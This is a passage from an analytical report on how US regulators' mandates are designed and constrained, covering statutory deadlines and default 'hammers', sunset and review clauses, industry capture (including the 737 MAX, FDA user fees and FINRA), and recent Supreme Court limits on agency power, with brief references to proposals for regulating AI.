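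*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015) examined about 2,700 deadlines that Congress set between 1995 and 2014 and found that agencies met 46 to 51 per cent of them. Agencies met nearly 80 per cent of the deadlines that courts set. One reason is that an agency faces consequences for ignoring a judge, whereas a missed statutory deadline may harm nobody except Congress, which in practice cannot sue. The comparison somewhat overstates the courts' effect, because the agency has often been working on the rule for years by the time a judge sets a date. Congress also sets tight deadlines, often allowing less than two years for a whole rule, although agencies take 500 to 600 days on average just to finish one they have already proposed.

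Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. Agencies facing a deadline were more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Staff hurrying to meet a deadline also have less time for problems for which Congress set none, even if those problems are worse.

Stiffer penalties for missing deadlines make regulators more punctual but can make their work worse. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The agency had to decide on most drugs within 12 months (later ten) and on the most promising ones within six. If it missed these deadlines for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its reviewers.

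Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). Under the new law, a promising drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate then fell about twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such rush before the law. They also followed 337 drugs from the deadline years. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

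The size of the effect is uncertain because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter had earlier told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that drugs rushed through before a deadline were two to three times more likely to leave the market for safety reasons, but FDA officials disputed that study. Drugs that reach the last month may also be difficult cases that would cause more problems under any timetable. Still, Carpenter and colleagues found evidence of a plausible mechanism. Staff settle the label warnings and the risk-management plan in the last weeks of a review, and these seem to suffer when time runs short. The deadlines also benefited patients who got a good drug sooner, and the study does not weigh that gain against the harm.

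### Rules that take effect if the agency is late

Congress can instead write a rule that takes effect if the agency does nothing. American lawyers call this a hammer. In 1976 Congress gave the EPA 18 months to set standards for hazardous waste sites. The agency took far longer, so in 1984 Congress wrote the consequences of delay into the law. The Environmental Law Reporter (1984) explained that Congress wanted companies to bury less waste and to recycle or treat more. The U.S. Code's *Standards applicable to owners and operators of hazardous waste treatment* still contains the timetable.

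| Waste | Months after 8 November 1984 | Default if the EPA had not acted |
|---|---|---|
| Certain solvents and dioxins | 24 | No disposal on land |
| Liquids high in cyanide, arsenic, lead and similar substances | 32 | No disposal on land |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 45 | Landfills and ponds only at sites built to modern standards, and only if the producer certified that it had no practical alternative |
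| Second third | 55 | The same |
| All remaining wastes | 66 | No disposal on land |

The EPA (1986) counted 72 deadlines in the law and described its default rules as typically "more draconian" than the agency's own. Waste companies faced a ban if the EPA missed a deadline, so they had good reason to give it data instead of slowing it down. Congress also let the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if the country did not have enough plants to treat a waste.

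The agency missed the 45-month and 55-month dates for some wastes, and the milder default applied to them for a while. But it finished the list by the last date, in May 1990, when the default would have been a ban. For wastes that the EPA listed after 1984, Congress allowed six months each and set no default. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* records that the agency missed those dates, that the Environmental Defense Fund sued, and that the agency issued the overdue standards in the 1990s under a court-approved schedule.

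This is unusually good evidence for hammers, because the agency, the law and the task were the same. The comparison is imperfect, since six months was never a realistic deadline for writing a rule. Haste caused problems here too. A court held that the last batch of standards did not deal properly with other dangerous substances that some wastes might contain, and the EPA had to redo part of the work.

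*Statutory Hammers* (Lipton 2026) argues that defaults now matter more for their effect on litigation. Suppose the Drone Office issues a safety rule that would cost operators $10 million, and a lawsuit costs $1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of overturning the rule. If no rule would replace it, suing saves the operators $3 million on average, three times what the lawsuit costs. If a statutory ban costing them $25 million would replace it, winning would leave them $15 million worse off.

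Lipton's main evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards that would take effect automatically unless a new consumer agency adjusted them within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied a lot of data, won looser limits on fees for small loans, and did not sue. They have since defended the rules in the Supreme Court. For the fees shops pay on debit card purchases, Congress told the Federal Reserve only to set a limit "reasonable and proportional" to cost. The Federal Reserve proposed 12 cents a purchase and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. A court upheld that rule in 2014, another struck it down in 2025, and the case is now on appeal.

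The contrast is striking but less clear than Lipton suggests. Mortgage lenders had just helped to cause a financial crisis and were in a weak position to fight a new rule. The challengers in the debit card cases were mostly shops, which wanted a lower limit. A strict default would have given them more reason to sue, since overturning the Federal Reserve's rule would have restored the strict limit. A hammer may therefore change who sues as much as it reduces the number of cases.

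Hammers also require the legislature to know what default would be tolerable. Congress could threaten to ban burying waste because companies had other ways to deal with it. Lipton recommends hammers for AI legislation too, but a default for a technology that legislators hardly understand could be badly wrong, and it would take effect when the agency had failed to produce anything better.

Some statutes point the default the other way. Under the original section 510(k), for example, the FDA's delay worked in the manufacturer's favour.

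### The states' experience with sunsets

A sunset clause also attaches a consequence to inaction, but here the regulator or its powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states had followed by the early 1980s. These laws gave many agencies an expiry date and required a review before that date. Supporters expected legislatures to close many useless boards, especially those that license occupations such as barbering.

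Few licensing boards closed. Reviewers often recommended that a state stop licensing an occupation, but its members turned up to defend their licences and hardly anyone opposed them. In 2015, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in the previous 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Roughly a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by about 1990, partly because the reviews took so much of legislators' time.

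Texas has made the most of expiry dates for agencies. A permanent commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own staff, reviews each agency about every 12 years. Since 1977, the state has abolished about 40 agencies and moved the work of about 50 more elsewhere. Most reviews end in a law that keeps the agency and changes how it works, so the expiry date mainly makes legislators pay attention to agencies they would otherwise ignore.

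However, anyone who can block a renewal can use that power to demand unrelated concessions. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors. The lieutenant governor had let the renewal stall to force a special session on other bills, including one about which public toilets transgender people could use. Legislators renewed the board that summer, but the delay had nothing to do with how well the board regulated doctors. A young regulator that depends on yearly renewals, as the Federal Radio Commission did, would find such a threat harder to survive.

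### Planned review

Scheduled review carries less risk, because the existing rules stay in force while the regulator reconsiders them, but it is also easier to ignore. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered agencies to review their old rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that only Bush's 90-day review of 1992 left a public record of what the agencies did, and that even one of his senior advisers found it hard to name specific changes that resulted.

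McCray and colleagues collected 32 American review schemes and found that only five both gathered new evidence and reopened the rule. More than half had never gone ahead, as far as the team could confirm, or had dealt only with minor matters such as paperwork. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. Others studied their rules but left them as they were. The highway safety agency, for example, produced a series of careful studies, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used one to revise a rule.

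The five successes were the EPA's air quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and two sets of nutrition guidelines, one for people and one for animals. The drug programme was a weak case because it depended on busy doctors to report side effects. The sample is small and informal, but in these cases outsiders had usually imposed the arrangement on the agency, and the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule.

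Aircraft safety shows the value of that separation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. The Board was once part of the same department as the FAA. After cargo doors failed on DC-10s in the early 1970s, critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the Board's advice, and Congress made the Board independent in 1975. It has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80 per cent of them.

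New evidence also costs money. The five-year reviews of air standards worked best for fine particles because Congress paid for ten years of research on the questions regulators would have to answer in the next reviews. Nobody has much reason to fund such studies when a rule looks permanent. *Regulatory Trial and Error* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) suggests that an agency can also design the rule itself to test whether the policy works. The Drone Office could allow deliveries in half the country's towns for two years and compare injuries there with those in the other half.

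Agencies have good reasons to resist revising their rules. McCray and colleagues heard from officials that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. Frequent changes are also unfair to a firm that has just spent heavily to comply. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, regulation scholars at Duke University, distinguish planned reviews, in which officials use their judgement each time, from rules that adjust automatically by a formula. A formula such as the one for merger thresholds saves effort and is predictable, but somebody must know in advance what to measure. Only planned reviews, then, suit a technology whose harms are still unknown.

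Congress set no date for such a review of the list of 189 hazardous air pollutants. It gave the EPA the power to add to the list and told it to review the list "periodically". The agency added its first pollutant, a solvent called 1-bromopropane, in January 2022, more than 31 years later. It did so in response to petitions from New York State and, earlier, a trade association for makers of competing solvents. With no deadline to look for new pollutants, the EPA could leave the old list in force by doing nothing.

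A fixed date would solve only part of this problem, because the regulator could still review the evidence and change nothing. A harsh default like the one for hazardous waste would be a poor remedy, since nobody can know beforehand whether a review will favour stricter or looser rules. Congress got around a similar difficulty with military base closures, which members wanted to keep out of their own districts. An independent commission studied the evidence and drew up a list, which took effect after the president approved it unless Congress voted it down. Congress did not do so in any of the five rounds. A statute could similarly require a regulator's scheduled review to include an expert panel, whose recommendation would take effect unless the regulator rejected it, with reasons, by a set date. Much would depend on who sat on the panel and who had paid for their earlier research.

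## What protects an unfinished mandate from capture by industry?

Whoever revises a mandate, whether through a scheduled review or an amendable list, needs facts, and the regulated companies usually have most of them. They also have the most money at stake. Scholars disagree about how companies turn these advantages into control of a regulator, and the best safeguards depend on the answer.

### Four accounts of capture

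Marver Bernstein, an American political scientist, argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions have a life cycle. Public anger leads to the creation of a commission, whose first members pursue the industry enthusiastically but have little experience. Then the public loses interest, but the commission still deals with the industry every day and gradually becomes its protector. If Bernstein was right, an unfinished mandate is especially vulnerable to capture, because the regulator fills in much of it after the public has lost interest.

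George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation because it can keep competitors out. Suppose a Drone Office rule costs ten million households $1 a year each and gives the money to five delivery companies. Each company gains $2 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but no household will spend time fighting a $1 charge. Carpenter and Moss think companies now seek less regulation more often than they seek more. They use the term "corrosive capture" for industry pressure that weakens rules or their enforcement.

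Companies can also get their way without buying influence, because a regulator in a complex field may need them to explain their own products. The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed in a formal model that even an honest regulator in this position may seem to favour the industry. Moss and Carpenter, in the *Conclusion* to their book on capture, add that the public may still be better off with such a regulator than with a ban or no regulation. They also describe cultural capture, in which officials absorb the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that its interests are the public's.

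Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), explains why a regulator might resist capture. An agency's power depends partly on whether doctors, journalists, judges and legislators think it competent. Approving a drug that kills people quickly damages the FDA's reputation, so the agency has its own reason to refuse a company's demands. But this incentive protects the public best against visible mistakes. Delaying a useful drug attracts less attention unless patients organise, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s. The incentive is also weaker for a new regulator, which has little reputation to defend.

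### Why capture is hard to prove

Stigler proposed inferring a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss quote another economist, Roger Noll, who objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss's stricter test for capture requires proof that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest.

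*Agency Hygiene* (Bagley 2010) shows how much evidence it takes to establish capture. Over five years, American pipeline accidents had killed 60 people and injured 230, and auditors had repeatedly criticised the federal pipeline regulator. Industry pressure might explain its poor record, but so might weak legal powers, a small budget or incompetent staff. Industry might instead have captured the state agencies that inspect many of the pipelines. An investigator would have to show that the regulator would have done its job more zealously without industry pressure.

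An undefined mandate makes capture even harder to prove, because it leaves the public interest vague and because there is no earlier policy to compare a new regulator's first rules with. The law invites companies to comment on draft rules, so their involvement proves little. Listeners and radio manufacturers, for example, wanted the Federal Radio Commission to refuse to open more channels in 1927, though critics long treated that refusal as a favour to established broadcasters. A new regulator can supply part of the missing baseline by publishing how it interprets its mandate.

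### Barkow's safeguards

Because capture is hard to prove and proof usually comes late, prevention matters more. American lawyers traditionally call an agency independent if it has several commissioners instead of one head, if the president can dismiss them only for good cause, and if it doesn't have to submit its rules to the White House for review. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow argues that these features often don't protect an agency enough from one-sided industry pressure. In the law journal Jotwell, a review of her article lists other protections, including guaranteed funding, required expertise, limits on officials' jobs in industry, links with state regulators and the power to gather and publish information.

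Barkow's main example of failure is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had all the traditional protections. By 2007, when imported toys with lead paint caused a scandal, it had about 420 staff, fewer than half as many as in 1980. It also had to give a manufacturer notice and time to object before warning the public about a named product.

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 with a single head but stronger practical defences against capture. The Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without an annual vote in Congress. It also publishes consumers' complaints about banks and lenders. Kruly (2018), in *Self-Funding and Agency Independence*, found that self-funded agencies are rare and, as a group, free of direct control by both Congress and the president.

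Guaranteed funding protects an agency from an annual budget fight, but a hostile director can still refuse to spend the money, and Congress can repeal the guarantee. In February 2025 the Bureau's acting director asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter and told staff to stop most work. That July, Congress cut the cap on the Bureau's funding by almost half.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

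The case for giving a regulator a single purpose relies heavily on the example of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress founded it in 1946 to control nuclear technology, mostly for weapons. A 1954 law also required it to encourage a private nuclear power industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker (2000) explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* that the government feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would stop nuclear power before it got started.

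The AEC's safety mandate was also unfinished. Engineers had little experience with power reactors, so the AEC could not write general standards for all parts of a reactor and instead judged each application separately. It would issue a construction permit while safety questions were still open, expecting to settle them before the reactor started operating.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design much less familiar than water-cooled reactors, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted the permit anyway and did not publish their report. Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent and its reports on reactor applications public. In 1966 a loose piece of metal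 blocked the reactor's coolant and caused a partial meltdown, though nobody was hurt.

The AEC tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different site in 1963. But the same commissioners supervised both sides, and according to an official NRC history, the agency gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as the agency assumed.

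By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to divide the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 93-438* (1974) gave safety to the new NRC and development to a separate administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. Although the split had removed the conflicting duty to promote nuclear power, a presidential commission found after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

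Congress had ordered the AEC to help companies, so its problem did not depend on pressure from them. The Minerals Management Service was in a similar position before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. It both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety, and Moss and Carpenter cite evidence that voters and legislators, as well as oil companies, pushed it towards more drilling.

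### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that new aircraft designs are safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of this work. At first the FAA appointed these employees, and they reported to it. In 2005 it introduced a system under which a company could choose them, and they reported to the company's managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

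The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The original design acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. A reading from a single sensor could set it off repeatedly.

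Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that important certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The FAA warned pilots. Its analysis suggested that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

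Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company has less need to deceive officials who will approve whatever it wants, so the FAA's dependence on Boeing for information explains the case better than full capture does. Boeing employees also did some of the FAA's work, and in a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who responded reported signs of undue pressure.

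Corrosive capture may have played a part in Congress, where manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation. A law passed three weeks before the first crash made it harder for the FAA to take work back from companies. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation but did not end it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies must disclose safety-critical systems. The FAA's acting head had estimated in 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines had also had a remarkably safe decade under delegation. But the FAA did not have enough experts of its own to decide which work it could safely leave to Boeing.

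### User fees at the FDA

The FDA solved its own shortage of reviewers by charging drug companies fees. Under the 1992 law that set its drug-review deadlines, a company pays a fee when it applies to sell a new drug, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. Fees now cover roughly three-quarters of the cost of reviewing new brand-name drugs. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

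Paying fees doesn't let a company buy a particular decision, and it can't take its application to a competing U.S. agency. The industry's influence comes mainly through renewal of the fees, which expire every five years. Before Congress votes on renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The FDA would lose much of its staff if the fees lapsed, so it has good reason to accept goals the companies like. At first it could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, which the companies had less interest in funding. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and removed it in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had turned out to cause heart attacks. Congress also required the FDA to consult patient and consumer groups and publish minutes of its talks with industry.

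Carpenter's finding that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems is the best evidence that the bargain affected the FDA's judgement, but fees without deadlines might have had no such effect. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety. Their estimate of the harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. On this evidence the fees probably helped patients overall, though tax funding might have made the FDA just as fast without requiring it to negotiate its goals with the companies it regulates.

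### Staff, advocates and outside reviewers

Officials who hope for a job in industry may go easy on it, but whether they do seems to depend on what future employers value. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally pursued cases harder than their colleagues, perhaps to show their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners, who can please a future employer by being generous, granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Banning officials from working for companies whose applications they handled would deal with the clearest risk, while a ban on the whole industry might put off the best recruits. Tai (2025), using a formal model applied to drug approval, found that stronger ethics rules may work better against capture than more transparency.

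A regulator can also pay someone to argue for the public. Many American states fund an official advocate who represents households when electricity companies ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth and colleagues found that regulators allowed the companies lower returns where such an advocate existed. Electricity customers share a simple interest in lower bills, but the people affected by a new technology may disagree about what they want. Moss and Carpenter report that advocates work best when they are expert, have public legitimacy and agree on their purpose.

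Outside review is another protection against capture. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the costs and benefits of many agencies' rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* argues that such an office is harder to capture because it deals with every industry, so each industry gains less from trying to influence it. But in the decade to 2011, 65 per cent of the people who met the office's staff about rules represented industry, about five times as many as represented public interest groups. Courts are less open to lobbying, but they usually act only after a decision has been made and when someone can afford to sue.

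Bagley proposed a permanent body to investigate capture across the government. Existing watchdogs leave a gap because GAO mostly works at the request of congressional committees, which may be under industry pressure, and agencies' inspectors general concentrate on fraud and waste. Congress has not created such a body, for reasons Bagley foresaw. Voters would hardly notice the reform, and the industries that benefit from capture would fight it.

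### When the industry pays for its own regulator

A self-regulatory organisation accepts the industry's money and expertise and relies on a government supervisor to limit the resulting bias. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers and which several 2026 proposals take as a model for regulating AI. Another is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes rules to prevent blackouts. Critics compare such bodies with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds and are usually paid by those same borrowers.

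| | FINRA | NERC | Credit-rating agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Brokers' fees | Charges passed on to electricity customers | The issuer of the bond |
| Governing board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Trustees independent of the industry | Directors of a private company |
| Can a regulated firm choose another body? | No | No | Yes |
| Government's power over the rules | The SEC can approve, reject or rewrite them | The energy regulator can approve them, send them back or order a new one | The SEC cannot dictate rating methods |

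FINRA's record is mixed. An internal review found that between 2003 and 2005 it received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, but it did not stop his fraud, which cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA's private status alone can't explain the failure, because the SEC, a government agency, missed Bernard Madoff's larger fraud despite six substantial complaints. FINRA deserves credit for publishing its records on financial advisers, but it evidently did not keep repeat offenders out. Research using those records found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that many of them found new jobs in the industry after losing their old ones.

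NERC's record shows how a supervisor can help. Its standards were voluntary for decades, until Congress made such standards enforceable after the blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. Industry teams draft the standards and industry members vote on them, a process that can be slow. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, NERC issued voluntary guidance on protecting power stations from cold. It was still preparing a binding standard when a worse freeze in February 2021 left more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses without power and killed over 200 people. The first binding cold-weather rules took effect in 2023.

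NERC moved faster after gunmen shot up a Californian substation in April 2013. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered it to propose a security standard within 90 days, and NERC did so in under 80. The order was not the only difference, because preparing hundreds of power stations for winter costs far more than guarding selected substations, but NERC could move fast when its supervisor set a date. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the commission can order a standard but can't write its own if the response is inadequate, whereas the SEC can add to FINRA's rules directly.

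The rating agencies lacked this kind of supervision and had to compete for customers. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated that highly in 2006. Many forecasters misjudged house prices, but there is separate evidence that who pays for ratings affects them. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those dates, Moody's tended to rate the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. The gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers.

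Industry money seems less dangerous when the company paying can't choose its inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the method of payment.

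FINRA and NERC prevent firms from choosing a lenient inspector, but people with industry ties may still dominate their boards. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn of "composition drift", in which a board drifts away from the public as its public governors' interests change, even though those governors remain a majority. They also argue that independence does little good if an inspector sees only what a company chooses to show it, and the FAA's ignorance of the final version of MCAS supports this argument.

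### The cost of keeping industry away

Keeping companies at a distance can leave a regulator ignorant of what they do. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, an article critical of the Bureau, argues that "insulation can be isolation" and that isolated agencies become too cautious and overlook everything outside their mission. The Bureau was also less inclined than comparable agencies to make rules through public notice and comment. This gives some support to the complaint that insulated agencies answer to too few people.

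Most of Barkow's safeguards don't require isolation, though. In-house experts can talk to companies without having to rely on their claims, and a legal right to data makes the regulator less dependent on companies' goodwill. Moss and Carpenter also favour drawing on several sources of advice, such as academics and state officials. The law can still require an insulated agency to publish its reasons and defend them in court. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* argues that clearer statutes and stricter procedures should make up for the protection lost as presidents gain more power to dismiss regulators.

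The NRC's history suggests that the complaint about caution is sometimes fair. It approved no new power reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of this, but companies also blamed slow and expensive reviews. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds that the recent reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warns that badly targeted changes could undermine public confidence. The AEC had lost that confidence by 1974, partly because it put the industry's growth first.

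## How far may a regulator define its own mandate under current law?

Courts limit how much power Congress may delegate to an agency and how far it may protect the officials who use that power, so Congress cannot always choose the clauses that would work best. A new American agency would face five such limits, all of which the Supreme Court has restated or tightened since 2022.

### The intelligible principle

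The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it to anyone else. Congress may still let an agency work out how to apply a law if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A law meets this test if it makes clear which policy the agency must pursue and where the agency's power stops.

*Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for delegating too much legislative power, both times in 1935. One law let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without specifying when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for almost every trade, with little guidance beyond a general aim of reviving the economy. By contrast, the Court has accepted the standards "public interest" for broadcasting and "requisite to protect the public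 health" for air quality.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) applied the test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC charges telephone companies to pay for services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter it divides the expected cost by the companies' expected revenue. In early 2022 the result was 25.2 per cent, so a company expecting revenue of $100 million owed $25.2 million. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that Congress had created a tax with no maximum.

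The Court disagreed by six to three. Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, and Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that this means enough but no more than is needed. A numerical cap might restrain the FCC less, since Congress could set it at $5 trillion. The ruling also helps agencies funded by fees, including the many American financial regulators that charge banks whatever they need without a statutory cap.

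The statute describes the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC must redefine as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC rewrite its own mandate. Kagan replied that the criteria stay the same even when the services change. The FCC may subsidise only services that are essential, affordable and already used by most residential customers. If Congress had instead promised everyone a landline, the programme would have become obsolete. Congress may therefore leave a regulator's subject matter open if the statute sets the criteria for what it includes.

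The decision did not cover two looser clauses about "advanced" and "additional" services, because nobody had challenged them separately. The Court also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy. Four justices showed interest in a stricter test in 2019, and the Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a future law.

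### Major questions

Even if Congress was allowed to grant a power, the agency must show that Congress did so. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power needs clear authorisation, and a vague phrase that might cover the power is not enough.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the EPA base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had normally considered equipment or methods that a plant could use to run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system included shifting production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The agency expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect, and six justices later held that the EPA lacked authority for it. They accepted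 that the word "system" could cover such a shift, but doubted that Congress would have left the future of coal to the agency in a vague, rarely used section. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad words so that agencies can deal with large problems it did not foresee.

The Court has treated other broad phrases similarly.

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the Court refused |
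|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine mandate covering 84 million people |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" student-aid rules | Cancelling $430 billion in student loans |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | "regulate" imports in an emergency | Tariffs of any size on any country |

In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts thought it significant that no president had used the emergency law for tariffs in half a century. This reasoning is a problem for a regulator of new technology, because there is no precedent the first time it uses a power. A court would probably be less suspicious if Congress had recently written the law to regulate that technology. The risk that a court will reject the agency's reading grows as the law ages and the agency applies it to something new, as the dispute over greenhouse gases from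 cars shows.

The doctrine's current strength is unclear. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three, including Kagan, thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine looks "more tenuous". That may be true for foreign affairs, where the principal dissent wanted an exception. But the three dissenters had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, so a domestic regulator should still expect most of the Court to apply some version of the doctrine.

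### The end of deference

Most disputes about an agency's powers are smaller. From 1984, courts followed the *Chevron* case and deferred to any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) ended this practice in *Loper Bright*, a challenge by herring-fishing companies to a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it, so a new regulator has good reason to publish its interpretations early and change them rarely.

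Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. The Court's examples include a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that term by regulation. Other laws let agencies do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under such laws, a judge decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly, but does not choose the definition. Courts also still defer to agencies on facts and policy.

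The best evidence of how much deference helped agencies comes from before the ruling, in Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's study of more than 1,500 agency interpretations in federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won about 77 per cent of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and about 39 per cent when judges decided without deference. The gap probably overstates the effect of deference, because judges may have applied *Chevron* more readily when they already agreed with the agency.

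Agencies have both won and lost in court since 2024. The FCC lost on broadband and the FDA on laboratory tests. But an old statute can still cover a new product if its wording fits. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by seven to two, a rule that treats some kits for assembling guns at home as firearms under a 1968 law. The Court did not defer to the agency. It relied on the law's definition, which includes weapons that people can readily convert to fire.

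### Who can dismiss the regulators

Congress can no longer rely on the traditional protection of commissioners from dismissal. Members of the FTC serve seven-year terms, and the agency's founding statute allowed a president to dismiss them early only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same clause.

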